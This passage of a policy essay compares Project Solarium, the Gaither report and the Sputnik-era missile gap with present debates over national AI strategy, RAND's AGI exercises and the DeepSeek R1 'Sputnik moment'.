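Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's special assistant for national security, wrote up the plan the next day. His memorandum, which Smith and colleagues reprint, called for a panel of about five people to write precise terms of reference for each strategy. The teams then had to cover everything needed to plan a major campaign, including forces, money, casualties, timetables, allies' reactions, and what Congress would have to do. Cutler wanted each team to prepare "in the same spirit that an advocate works up a case" for court.

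Task Force A, under Kennan, argued for containment. Task Force B, under James McCormack, an air force general who knew nuclear weapons well, argued for drawing a line that Soviet forces could not cross without starting a general war. Task Force C, under Vice Admiral Richard Conolly, argued for rollback, which meant trying to reverse communist gains by political pressure, covert action and military means. Each team had about seven members drawn from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the diplomatic service. Eisenhower had hoped for more outsiders, such as economists, but his staff failed to get them.

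The teams worked for about six weeks in the basement of the National War College in Washington. The planners gave them a cover story and told the experts briefing them only that they were helping with a college project. Kennan later said that fifty to a hundred people were involved and that nobody outside knew. The timetable called for trial presentations in mid-June, criticism from the panel, and a second trial ten days later.

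The teams were less strictly rival advocates than Cutler had planned. Kennan recalled that his team could say where it disagreed with its assigned position. Task Force C moderated its case and rejected NSC-68's idea that a year of maximum danger was approaching. Smith and colleagues write that the teams worked in isolation until their first run-through, but the plan they reprint provides for "frequent plenary sessions" to exchange ideas. They also say that the chairmen believed in the strategies they presented, but their only example is Kennan, who did believe in his. The original list of names had a Columbia University scholar leading Task Force B and the lawyer John McCloy leading Task Force C. It listed McCormack as an ordinary member and Conolly as a reserve.

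### From the briefing to NSC 162/2

After the teams presented in turn on 16 July, Eisenhower gave his own view. According to an account that Smith and colleagues quote, he quickly ruled out any policy that allies would not support, that cost too much, or that raised the risk of general war. These criteria excluded most of the rollback policy.

Eisenhower asked the teams to merge their findings, but most of the members resisted. Cutler's planning board at the National Security Council did the work instead, and by 30 July it had a paper with five recommendations, which the historian William Pickett has matched to the teams. Kennan's team contributed three: a strong retaliatory force, support for friendly nations centred on Japan and Germany, and limits on foreign aid. Task Force B contributed the proposal to announce which areas the United States would go to war over. Task Force C contributed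 only selective actions "of a limited scope" against Soviet-dominated areas inside the free world.

The argument about money continued into the autumn. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and others wanted a fast military build-up, and the treasury secretary and the budget director replied that the country could not sustain one. The Joint Chiefs also ran a separate study that contributed to the result. Robert Bowie, who then headed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, later pointed out that Solarium itself had produced no strategy.

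NSC 162/2, dated 30 October, defined the basic problem as meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the US economy or undermining the country's values and institutions. The strategy, which became known as the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons because they were cheaper than large conventional forces. It aimed to contain communism without trying to overthrow it where it already ruled.

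Historians still disagree about which team won. Kennan was sure that his had. H. W. Brands and Campbell Craig both think Task Force B mattered most, because it dealt with the danger of nuclear war. Pickett and several others see a blend of all three. This is a problem for Smith and colleagues, who list clarity as the method's first strength and expect it to stop the final strategy from becoming a diluted mixture. Solarium was clearer about what the government would not do. It effectively ended rollback as a serious option, although the president's party had campaigned on liberation only months before.

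### How a forgotten exercise became a model

For thirty years hardly anyone thought Solarium important. Eisenhower's government never repeated it or adopted it as standard procedure, and Eisenhower left it out of his memoirs. Fortune magazine described it in 1956, with some mistakes, and a few scholars took the story from that article. In 1972 an army interviewer spoke to Harold Johnson, who had served on Task Force C and later became army chief of staff. Johnson mentioned Solarium, but the interviewer changed the subject.

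Hudson traces how this changed. After Vietnam and Watergate, Eisenhower's calm presidency looked better than it had in 1961. His secretary's files, opened in 1977, showed that he had been much more in command than people had assumed. Pickett requested the Solarium papers under the Freedom of Information Act and got them in 1985, just as historians were looking for examples of Eisenhower's skill. Then the Cold War ended well for the United States, which seemed to vindicate a strategy of patience. When the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went badly, former officials and analysts began calling for a new Solarium. Michèle Flournoy and Shawn Brimley published the most careful of these proposals in 2008. They asked for regular reviews and exercises that would spread Solarium's benefits across the government, rather than a rerun.

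The documents show who argued what, and how parts of those arguments reached the July paper. The larger claim, that the exercise educated senior officials and won them over to the president's view, rests mostly on what participants said long afterwards. Andrew Goodpaster, an army officer on Task Force C who later became Eisenhower's staff secretary, made this claim in 1967 and went further in the 1980s. He called Solarium Eisenhower's way of forging a "single controlling idea" for the administration, after which the president no longer had to influence every decision. The best-known tribute, that Eisenhower showed his "intellectual ascendancy over every man in the room", also comes from Goodpaster. He attributed it to Kennan, who did not dispute it when Goodpaster repeated it in front of him in 1988.

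These witnesses agree, but they admired Eisenhower and gave their accounts knowing how the Cold War was going. The dispute over the defence budget that autumn suggests that a good deal of persuading remained after the briefing.

Hudson thinks the reputation is deserved. In his view, Solarium served several purposes at once, and each later generation has found a different one in it. That flexibility explains much of its appeal, but it also lets people cite Solarium in support of almost any kind of strategic review. Anyone who proposes copying it should therefore say which part they mean.

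### What rival teams are supposed to prevent

The most common reason given for copying Project Solarium is its use of competing teams. The same drafters wrote every option in NSC-68, including the ones they rejected, and competing teams are meant to prevent this. If each option has its own team, with its own experts and access to the same intelligence, each team will try to give the person deciding the strongest case for its option.

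Competition also makes it easier to disagree, because officers assigned to attack current policy don't risk looking disloyal, as they might in an ordinary meeting. Each team must also say what its strategy would cost and what allies and Congress would have to do, which makes it harder to hide a weak plan behind strong language. Because the teams present on the same day, listeners can compare their assumptions.

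Michael Gallagher, who has made one of the most detailed studies of Project Solarium, thinks it helped by slowing the administration down and forcing it to look hard at its course. He also found that the teams had incomplete intelligence, so their experts often had to speculate. Competition between teams can expose a guess, but it can't replace missing information. This matters for AI because developers are often unsure what their next system will be able to do.

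Advocacy also has a drawback, because a team rewarded for making the best case has a reason to play down its weak points. The listener has to find them, so the method shifts much of the work from the people who write papers to the person who hears them.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The best-known attempt to reuse the method was for cybersecurity. Congress created the bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission in its defence authorisation act for 2019. The commission split into three teams, one working on deterring attackers, one on confronting them continually in cyberspace (persistent engagement), and one on international norms of behaviour. It then combined their work into a strategy it called layered deterrence and sent Congress more than 75 recommendations.

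Congress wrote about two dozen of these recommendations into law within a year, including one that created the post of National Cyber Director. This was a good result for a commission, but it is weak evidence that competing teams help, because Congress has also adopted proposals from commissions that never used them. The three approaches were compatible enough to combine, and legislators could vote for the recommendations they liked and ignore the rest. Nobody had to reject a team's strategy, as Eisenhower did on 16 July.

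James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies blamed the audience, according to Smith and colleagues. The original teams reported only to the president, who knew the subject extremely well, while the commission reported to hundreds of legislators whose knowledge of it varied widely.

Smith and colleagues still want governments to try the method on questions such as falling birth rates, migration driven by climate change, and public health. They wrote their paper for a fellowship at Oxford that supports senior British civil servants. They recommend one or two trials before the method becomes a regular part of government, and they list many unsolved problems. A domestic review might need public consent, so secrecy could do harm. Small teams work fast but leave out many points of view. Power over domestic policy is also spread across more institutions than power over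 defence was in 1953, and it is unclear whose authority could replace Eisenhower's.

The last problem is at least as hard for AI, because a president who had chosen a strategy would still have to persuade private companies to follow it.

### Rival strategies for AI

Most of the work that sets out competing AI strategies comes from RAND, the American research institute. None of it is presented as a new Solarium, but it is based on the same belief that officials should compare whole strategies before they commit to one.

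Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, use past surprises to explain why this should be done early. The attacks of September 11 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Officials could see the forces behind these events, but most had not planned for the worst forms they might take. Chorev and Predd want policymakers to debate competing AI strategies "with humility and caution" and to be ready to change their plans when events intervene. Eisenhower, by contrast, wanted to settle on a strategy that would last.

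The strategies come from Mazarr and Agachi, who drew on a survey of existing AI strategy documents to construct six archetypes, each with a different national aim. The table follows *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, so the table's wording is only a rough guide to RAND's. Alignment, in the fourth row, means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

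| Strategy | How the United States would succeed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible technological leadership | It keeps its lead in frontier models and chips | Open models spread the technology and erode the lead |
| Domestic diffusion | It puts AI to use in every sector | Disruption to jobs and cautious officials slow adoption |
| Global network predominance | Other countries depend on its chips and cloud services | They resent this and turn to subsidised Chinese products |
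| Domestic safety and alignment | It licenses models and earns trust in them | Innovation slows while other countries ignore the rules |
| Shared benefits for Americans | Better jobs and health care keep the public on side | Inequality and distrust undermine support |
| Shared benefits for the world | It helps other countries with health, education and climate | Money is short and China may do it better |

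Eisenhower's three alternatives were different answers to the question of what to do about Soviet power. These six mostly differ in emphasis, and a president could approve all of them at once. They conflict only when something is scarce. For example, licensing models may slow the companies that are supposed to keep the lead, and money spent on health systems abroad can't be spent on retraining workers at home. To make the archetypes compete, a panel like Cutler's would have to give every team the same budget and the same hard case. It could also add strategies from outside the list. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes one that seeks to avoid disaster on the way to AGI without either winning the race or slowing it.

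RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises provide hard cases of this kind. In each one, participants play the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. They face a crisis, discuss options their staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. Girven reports that the team had run 52 of these two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios, by October 2025, and RAND now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series in which 119 people worked through a scenario about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

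In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a scenario they ran six times. Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. The participants could not agree on a response because they disagreed about what the news meant. Some thought whoever reached AGI first would hold a lasting advantage, and wanted aggressive action even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

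Unlike Solarium, these exercises don't give participants a strategy to defend, and the president they advise is fictional. Two hours is also too short to work out what an option would cost. But the exercises show how an AI version of Solarium would need to divide its teams. One team could assume that the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, another that rivals would soon catch up, and a third that an uncontrolled system is the greater danger to both sides. Each would then have to present the evidence for its assumption. NSC-68 was written without a similar contest over its picture of Soviet aims.

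Predd has since moved closer to that kind of work. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) aim to turn a polarised argument into concrete strategies, though they hope for more agreement than a contest between teams would produce.

### A European report on the Draghi model

European proposals draw on a different precedent. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on why the European Union's economy was falling behind. The president of the European Commission had asked for it. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) proposes that she commission a similar "AGI Preparedness Report" on how Europe can gain from AGI without losing its independence, how its institutions can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable.

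Negele and colleagues would copy Draghi's narrow focus, his willingness to recommend unpopular measures, and his habit of saying who should do what and by when. They also want a lead author of similar standing, who would report directly to the Commission president but write independently. Draghi had a team of 11 Commission staff and consulted leading academics. The new team would also need AI researchers, including some who work at the leading companies, and Negele and colleagues suggest paying several times normal EU salaries to get them. The new report would have to go further than Draghi's into defence and intelligence, where national governments guard their powers closely. They want it finished within six months and presented to the heads of government at a special event.

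Negele and colleagues raise an obvious objection to copying the method of Draghi's review, which is that a year after his report, the EU had fully implemented 43 of its 383 recommendations, about 11 per cent. They reply that the report changed how Europeans discuss competitiveness and gave leaders cover for difficult decisions. They also think a wrong decision about AGI could waste hundreds of billions of euros on data centres if the technology takes a different direction, and that Europe may not have time to try again.

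Both arguments are somewhat persuasive, but changing the debate is a modest achievement if AGI could arrive as early as 2030, as they believe. Draghi's report also resembles NSC-68 more than Solarium, because Draghi gave one authoritative answer and tried to persuade governments to accept it.

Solarium's method might suit part of the task better. Negele and colleagues list five positions Europe could take on how the world handles AGI: leave it to the market, call for a pause once risks pass an agreed threshold, back an American bid for dominance, work for a single international project, or support many projects under a global regulator. Europe cannot pursue all of these at once. A single author would have to argue for one, or blur the differences between them to keep the support of 27 governments. Five small teams could each argue for a different position in front of the leaders who will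 have to choose.

### One president, chosen options and a moving target

Eisenhower's role is the hardest part of Solarium to copy. It took little of his time, perhaps a day at the start and another at the end. But he had spent a career in military command and planning, and could question a general about war plans as an equal. A president who knew less about AI than Eisenhower did about war might choose the team with the best speaker. Participants in RAND's exercises found that they had to judge technical claims, such as whether a company had really reached AGI, before they could give any advice. Good advisers could help a president judge such claims, though many of the best informed work for AI companies.

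Critics also say that Eisenhower had decided the outcome beforehand. Richard Immerman, a historian who generally admires Eisenhower, wrote that the president "stacked the deck". Eisenhower wanted Kennan to lead the containment team, and he kept Nitze out. He put Goodpaster on the rollback team to restrain it. The planners considered but quietly dropped a fourth team, which would have argued for a preventive war that might have begun with an American nuclear strike. Melvyn Leffler has noted that no team argued for easing tensions with Moscow either, though Stalin had died that March. Hudson calls Immerman's evidence circumstantial, but the omission of these options is documented.

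This objection is serious if the purpose of the exercise was to find the best strategy. It matters less if the president wanted to test a view he already held and persuade his officials of it, which is closer to what Goodpaster and Bowie described. For AI, the danger is that a government will hold what looks like an open competition after excluding the options that matter most. If Trump's "super intelligence" task force set up rival teams under its present instructions, the teams could argue about how to win the race, but none could argue for slowing it by agreement with China. To avoid this, someone other than the sponsor would have to choose at least one of the options to be argued.

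Solarium took about five months from the first conversation to NSC 162/2, which is fast for a government, but the technology was moving quickly too, and the strategy soon needed revision. In August 1954 a new paper, NSC 5422/2, accepted that the Soviet Union would have a substantial nuclear force by some point between 1956 and 1959, and that a war could then destroy civilisation. Eisenhower came to believe that no war with the Soviet Union would stay limited. Ionut Popescu, one of the few scholars who think Solarium failed on its own terms, points out that defence costs kept rising despite it. He thinks Eisenhower relied too much on his ability to predict how growth, defence spending and deficits would affect one another, and should have adjusted as he went along.

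AI changes faster than nuclear weapons did in the 1950s, and it has already upset assumptions about policy. Negele and colleagues give the example of companies putting more computing power into running their models and relying less on ever larger training runs, which could alter what governments need to regulate. The understanding of the technology at the start of a five-month review might be out of date by the end. It therefore makes sense for a review to address questions that change slowly, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of a lead or what to offer China, and to decide beforehand what news would reopen it. Negele and colleagues ask whether Europe should tie faster decision-making to developments such as AI systems that can work on their own for a month. Between reviews, short exercises like RAND's could test the chosen strategy against new developments.

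Supporters of Solarium argue that its method can be reused even though 1953 was different. Hudson quotes a policy analyst who wrote in 2014 that a methodology "is reusable whereas a policy may not be". A government can use three teams whether or not China resembles the Soviet Union, but the method also needs a person with the power to decide and the knowledge to judge, options that really conflict, and enough time to develop them. There is also little evidence that it works, because no president since Eisenhower is known to have tried it and the cyberspace commission changed the most important part.

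The best argument for trying a Solarium-style exercise on AI is that it would take few people and little time. Kennan estimated that the original involved at most a hundred people, and it took the teams about six weeks and the president a few days. A government could test the method on one narrow question, such as what to do if a company says it has built AGI and asks for help. If the exercise failed, the government would have lost little more than a summer's work.

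## Sputnik, the Gaither report and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans took it as proof that their country had fallen behind. Within a year the United States had created a civilian space agency and a federal education programme. For about four years many politicians and officials also believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. A "Sputnik moment" now means an event that makes a country realise a rival has overtaken it. Commentators applied the phrase to AI in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

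People who apply the phrase to AI often claim both that a shock can mobilise a country and that the shock shows how far ahead the rival is. The events of 1957 to 1961 give some support to the first claim but are strong evidence against the second.

### What the satellite showed

The rocket that launched Sputnik was more worrying than the satellite itself, which was harmless. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) describes the satellite as an aluminium ball 22 inches across that weighed about 180 pounds and sent out a regular beep. But the Soviets ran their missile and satellite programmes together, and in late August they had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The United States did not yet have a working ICBM, and nobody had a defence against one in flight.

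Eisenhower, in *The President's News Conference* (1957), told reporters five days after Sputnik's launch that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He granted that it proved the Soviets had a very powerful rocket, but said it showed nothing about accuracy, and that nobody could judge a missile's usefulness in war without knowing how accurate it was. He did not add that one launch is also poor evidence of how many missiles a country can build, which mattered more in the end. Few people in Congress were as careful. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon", according to NASA's history of its origins.

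The United States might have been able to launch a satellite before Sputnik. In 1955 the administration chose a navy project called Vanguard over an army proposal based on the existing Redstone rocket, although the army's satellite could have been ready a year earlier. Eisenhower wanted a scientific project that would not slow down work on missiles or expose military technology. He also wanted to establish that a satellite could pass over other countries without their permission, because he hoped to use satellites for spying later. Sputnik set that precedent when it crossed almost every country on earth and no government protested. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn.

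The launch did not surprise American intelligence much either. It had estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it before the end of that year. Vince Houghton, a historian of intelligence, is wary of this account. He told Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that such documents sometimes serve to protect the agency that releases them. His caution is reasonable because Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, but both estimates predate the launch, so nobody could have written them as an excuse. The agencies still underrated Soviet engineers. Quarles admitted to the National Security Council (1957) on 10 October that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was more advanced than they had believed.

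Eisenhower had also heard warnings about the effect on public opinion. In 1954 Richard Bissell of the CIA urged that the United States launch the first satellite for prestige. In 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to the president, called the satellite effort "a race that we cannot afford to lose". The shock of October 1957 therefore came partly from a decision not to race, which most of the public did not know about.

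### Eisenhower's calm and its cost

At the council meeting on 10 October, Eisenhower told his officials to say that the government had a good satellite plan and would stick to it. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, agreed and warned against drawing all of American science into a race. The main doubter was Arthur Larson, who ran the government's information agency. He thought repeated defeats like this would do tremendous damage, and suggested that the United States plan to be first with something bigger, such as a manned satellite or a trip to the moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not try to beat the Soviets in every branch of basic research.

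Eisenhower was more flexible in private. On 8 October he had asked the outgoing defence secretary to have the army prepare a rocket as a second way of reaching orbit, but the order did not reach the army's missile centre in Alabama until 8 November. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik 2, with a dog on board and a payload of about 1,100 pounds.

Eisenhower's reassurances failed. According to NASA's history, his greatest error in the episode was neglecting its psychological side, and many people concluded that he was out of touch. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saw an issue that mattered to the country and could help his party and his career. According to one of his aides, on the night of the launch he began planning a public investigation of the missile and satellite programmes. Eisenhower judged the satellite better than his critics did, but he could not show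 the public much of the intelligence behind his judgment.

### A report ordered before the shock

On 7 November 1957, four days after the launch of Sputnik 2, a panel of outside experts presented Eisenhower with a secret report called *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. It is usually called the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the National Security Council had authorised the study on 4 April, six months before the launch of the first Sputnik, so it was not commissioned in response to Sputnik. The council was considering a federal programme of shelters against nuclear attack and wanted to know how shelters compared with other ways of protecting civilians.

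The panel had finished much of its work before October. It decided early to draw together existing studies instead of inventing new schemes. Gaither had handed over the leadership in September because of illness. More than ninety people took part, including advisers and staff.

The panel looked well beyond shelters and concluded that the best protection for civilians was a bomber force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. It believed that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, did not yet have such a force. According to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, only 157 bombers, a tenth of the force, were ready to take off within the expected warning time. The panel also feared that the Soviet Union might be able to attack with 100 ICBMs by late 1959. It proposed spending $44 billion over five years, with $19 billion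 for the striking forces and troops for limited wars and $25 billion for protecting people and cities. Defence spending was then about $38 billion a year.

Robert Lovett, who had advised on the prose of NSC-68, sat on the panel's advisory committee. He told the president that the members had reached their conclusions against their own inclinations. Eisenhower thanked them warmly but doubted that the country could carry out the whole programme. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that he asked whether the panel wanted to bring back government controls on the economy. He remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt every recommendation, whatever the effect on its people. He wanted neither panic nor complacency, and thought Sputnik had perhaps helped in this respect. John Foster Dulles, the secretary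 of state, warned that building shelters for Americans alone would lose the country its European allies. He also feared that heavy military spending would leave too little for the economic contest with Moscow.

Eisenhower's officials then went through each of the 26 recommendations. They planned to have a third of the bombers on alert by mid-1959. The panel wanted 600 ICBMs by the end of fiscal 1963, but the Pentagon planned for 130. The Pentagon also put off deciding whether to install missile defences until research was further along, and turned down blast shelters for the bomber bases because keeping bombers on alert and dispersing them would protect them better for the money. This was a sensible response to an alarming report. More bombers on alert would be useful however many missiles the Soviets had, while the case for 600 ICBMs depended much more on a guess about Soviet numbers.

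The Gaither panel had nearly finished its review when Sputnik was launched, so the shock did not prompt it. Sputnik drew more attention to the panel's work, much as the Korean War had for NSC-68, though Eisenhower resisted the resulting pressure better than Truman could. This supports Chorev and Predd's advice to debate AI strategies early. The Gaither panel took seven months, and a government that appointed a similar panel only after a shock would probably have to make its first decisions without the panel's findings.

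### New agencies and money for science

The lasting American response came in 1958. In February the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to pursue advanced military technology. In July Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA, and the agency opened on 1 October. The National Defense Education Act followed in September, providing federal student loans and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) links both acts to worry about Soviet technology after the launch.

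The clearest budget figures are those for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for research at universities. Its own funding tables, from NSF, give these totals:

| Fiscal year | Funding |
|---|---|
| 1956 | $16.0 million |
| 1957 | $38.6 million |
| 1958 | $49.5 million |
| 1959 | $132.9 million |
| 1961 | $175.0 million |
| 1968 | $500.3 million |

Sputnik accelerated growth in NSF funding that was under way before the launch. Funding rose 2.7 times between 1958 and 1959, but it had already more than doubled between 1956 and 1957, and the 1957 fiscal year ended three months before the launch. NSF's *Golden Age of Growth* dates the often-mentioned tenfold increase to the whole decade from 1957 to 1967. NASA's budget also rose later, reaching almost 5 per cent of federal spending during the Apollo programme.

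Much of the new money went to weapons. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, write that after 1957 the government started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time. Some of that haste was a response to suspected Soviet missiles that nobody had observed.

### Counting missiles that were not there

The missile gap compared the ICBMs the United States planned to build with those American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have. The American figures were reasonably firm, but the Soviet figures were badly wrong. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which includes a 1968 paper by the analyst Howard Stoertz for the agency's leaders, dates the greatest overestimate to December 1957, just after the two Sputniks. The later figures come from national estimates and from dissents by the armed services.

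| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957, joint estimate | Up to 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960, joint estimate | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| 1960, air force | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| 1960, army and navy | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10 to 25 launchers in service |

Even the last of these was too high. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), an estimate from two years later, found that the Soviets had deployed the missile behind the Sputnik scare on only four launchers at one site. The missile was powerful and reliable, but the same features that made it good at lifting satellites made it a cumbersome weapon, so around 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build very few and wait for a smaller successor.

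American analysts learned a good deal about Soviet missile tests from radar and intercepted signals, but they knew almost nothing about production or missiles in the field. In early 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, drafted a note admitting that the evidence on numbers was so thin that his colleagues would have preferred to give none. Defence planners needed numbers, so the analysts estimated them from what Soviet factories could build and how much they thought Moscow would want the weapon. When they found no missile bases, they reasoned that the bases might be hidden.

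With little evidence available, American analysts relied partly on Soviet boasts. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, declared that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. The armed services also had money at stake. The air force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, gave the highest estimates. The army and navy gave low figures, which may also have suited them, since a bigger air force programme would have competed with theirs. In April 1960 a small interagency group reported that the test range was the only Soviet ICBM site in operation, but the official forecast had hardly changed by the presidential election that November.

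John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, used the forecasts to campaign on the missile gap, as did Senator Stuart Symington, Truman's former air force secretary. People inside the government leaked intelligence to Eisenhower's opponents, and the press exaggerated Soviet claims. Eisenhower could not settle the argument because his own intelligence agencies were forecasting a large Soviet force, and secret U-2 spy flights had not photographed enough of the Soviet Union to prove them wrong. He had also stopped those flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints. It is unclear how many votes the issue changed.

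One photograph of a missile base would have shown that the Soviets had some missiles, but to show that they had few, the United States had to look almost everywhere a base could be. It did this with Corona, a secret spy satellite that Eisenhower approved in February 1958. Sputnik had made this easier by helping to establish the principle that satellites could fly over foreign territory. Corona's first fully successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over it. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that only a few ICBMs were operational and that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September analysts had enough photographs to accept this, and the fears that Sputnik had raised proved mistaken.

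In September 1961 the air force still thought the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers in service. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the new evidence did support the earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Washington had been right that the Soviet Union was building many missiles but wrong about which kind. The United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

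### DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the best models that American companies had made public, and DeepSeek gave away its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Six days later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the release to Sputnik (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17 per cent, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion that day.

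DeepSeek's apparently low costs alarmed investors. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, puts the training cost of V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, at $5.6 million, against an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3's full cost, including hardware, staff and failed experiments, was much higher. Still, the figure suggested that companies might need fewer expensive chips than the market had assumed, and that American developers would face stronger competition.

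Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, argued that DeepSeek's release was in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik. In 1957 few people thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one. DeepSeek was a private company that had done impressive work cheaply in what Zakaria considers the most important technology of the future, despite years of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This is a good reason to take Chinese companies seriously, but it does not show that they were ahead.

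Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* notes that DeepSeek's R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on three standard tests, two in mathematics and one in programming, and cost about a twenty-seventh as much to use. But it mentions signs that R1 did worse on private tests of practical tasks. It suggests that historians may find a truer Sputnik moment in 2016, when a Google program's victory at the board game Go alarmed China.

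Huw Roberts's RUSI analysis defines a Sputnik moment as one in which China surpasses American capabilities. DeepSeek's R1 fell short of that standard. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips bought before Washington restricted their sale in October 2023, and its founder called access to chips the company's biggest problem. Western companies already knew many of its techniques and could combine them with far more computing power. Roberts thinks a real Sputnik moment could come in two ways. China might use AI across its economy so much better than the United States that Americans slowly realise they made the wrong choices. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different approach to AI, such as systems modelled more closely on the brain, while American companies are still building larger versions of the current kind. The first, slower route might be more dangerous, because no single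 event would force officials to react.

In CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan similarly called R1 "not a Sputnik moment, yet". DeepSeek relied on American chips and openly published research, whereas the Soviets had built Sputnik largely without American help. Developers in each country also build on the other's work, so the AI race has no single end point comparable to the first orbit. Atalan wanted more support for open models and better-targeted export controls so that the next Chinese release would not be a Sputnik moment.

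Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought the Sputnik comparison revealed more about American neuroses than about R1. He argued that if an American university had produced the same model, people would have celebrated it without two weeks of panic. Malik also dismissed the AI companies' forecasts of agents joining the workforce as fantasy, which now looks wrong, but he was still right that part of the reaction was about who had made the model.

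By late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best models with freely available weights were Chinese and some months behind. The race was close, but there had been no reversal of the kind Andreessen's comparison implied. People still made the comparison. In July 2026, *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) described an AI model trained in China as today's equivalent of Sputnik, which suggests that the comparison no longer depends on R1 or on China having taken the lead.

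### Can a shock mobilise a country?

After Sputnik, the United States spent more on science in 1958 and later became more open to foreign talent. The Marginal Revolution post *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* asks why DeepSeek's R1 had no similar effect. In 2025 President Trump proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 56 per cent and the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, by nearly 40 per cent, although Congress decides the final budgets. Meanwhile, foreign scientists were leaving or staying away.

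One reason may be that private investment in AI was already large. Just before the market fell, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, and according to the post, large technology companies now spend more on research than the whole federal government does. In 1957 private companies had little reason to launch satellites themselves, so a response had to come from the federal government. But companies are unlikely to replace all the basic research that public agencies fund, and a government that relied on them could miss what made the 1958 response last.

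Washington also had a cheaper remedy for R1. DeepSeek depended on American chips, so officials could try to slow it down by tightening export controls. Eisenhower had no comparable way to slow the Soviet rocket program. Party politics also differed. In 1957 the Democrats controlled the Senate, and Johnson could use his committee to keep the subject in the news. In early 2025 the president's party controlled both houses of Congress and had less reason to hold hearings on whether the country was falling behind.

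The claim about mobilisation therefore applies to AI only in a weak form. A shock makes it easier to pass measures that people already want, provided someone in power gains from pushing them. It does little to show which measures are worth passing. After Sputnik, the same alarm helped win funding for student loans and for a hurried missile build-up to close a gap that did not exist.

### Does the shock measure the rival's lead?

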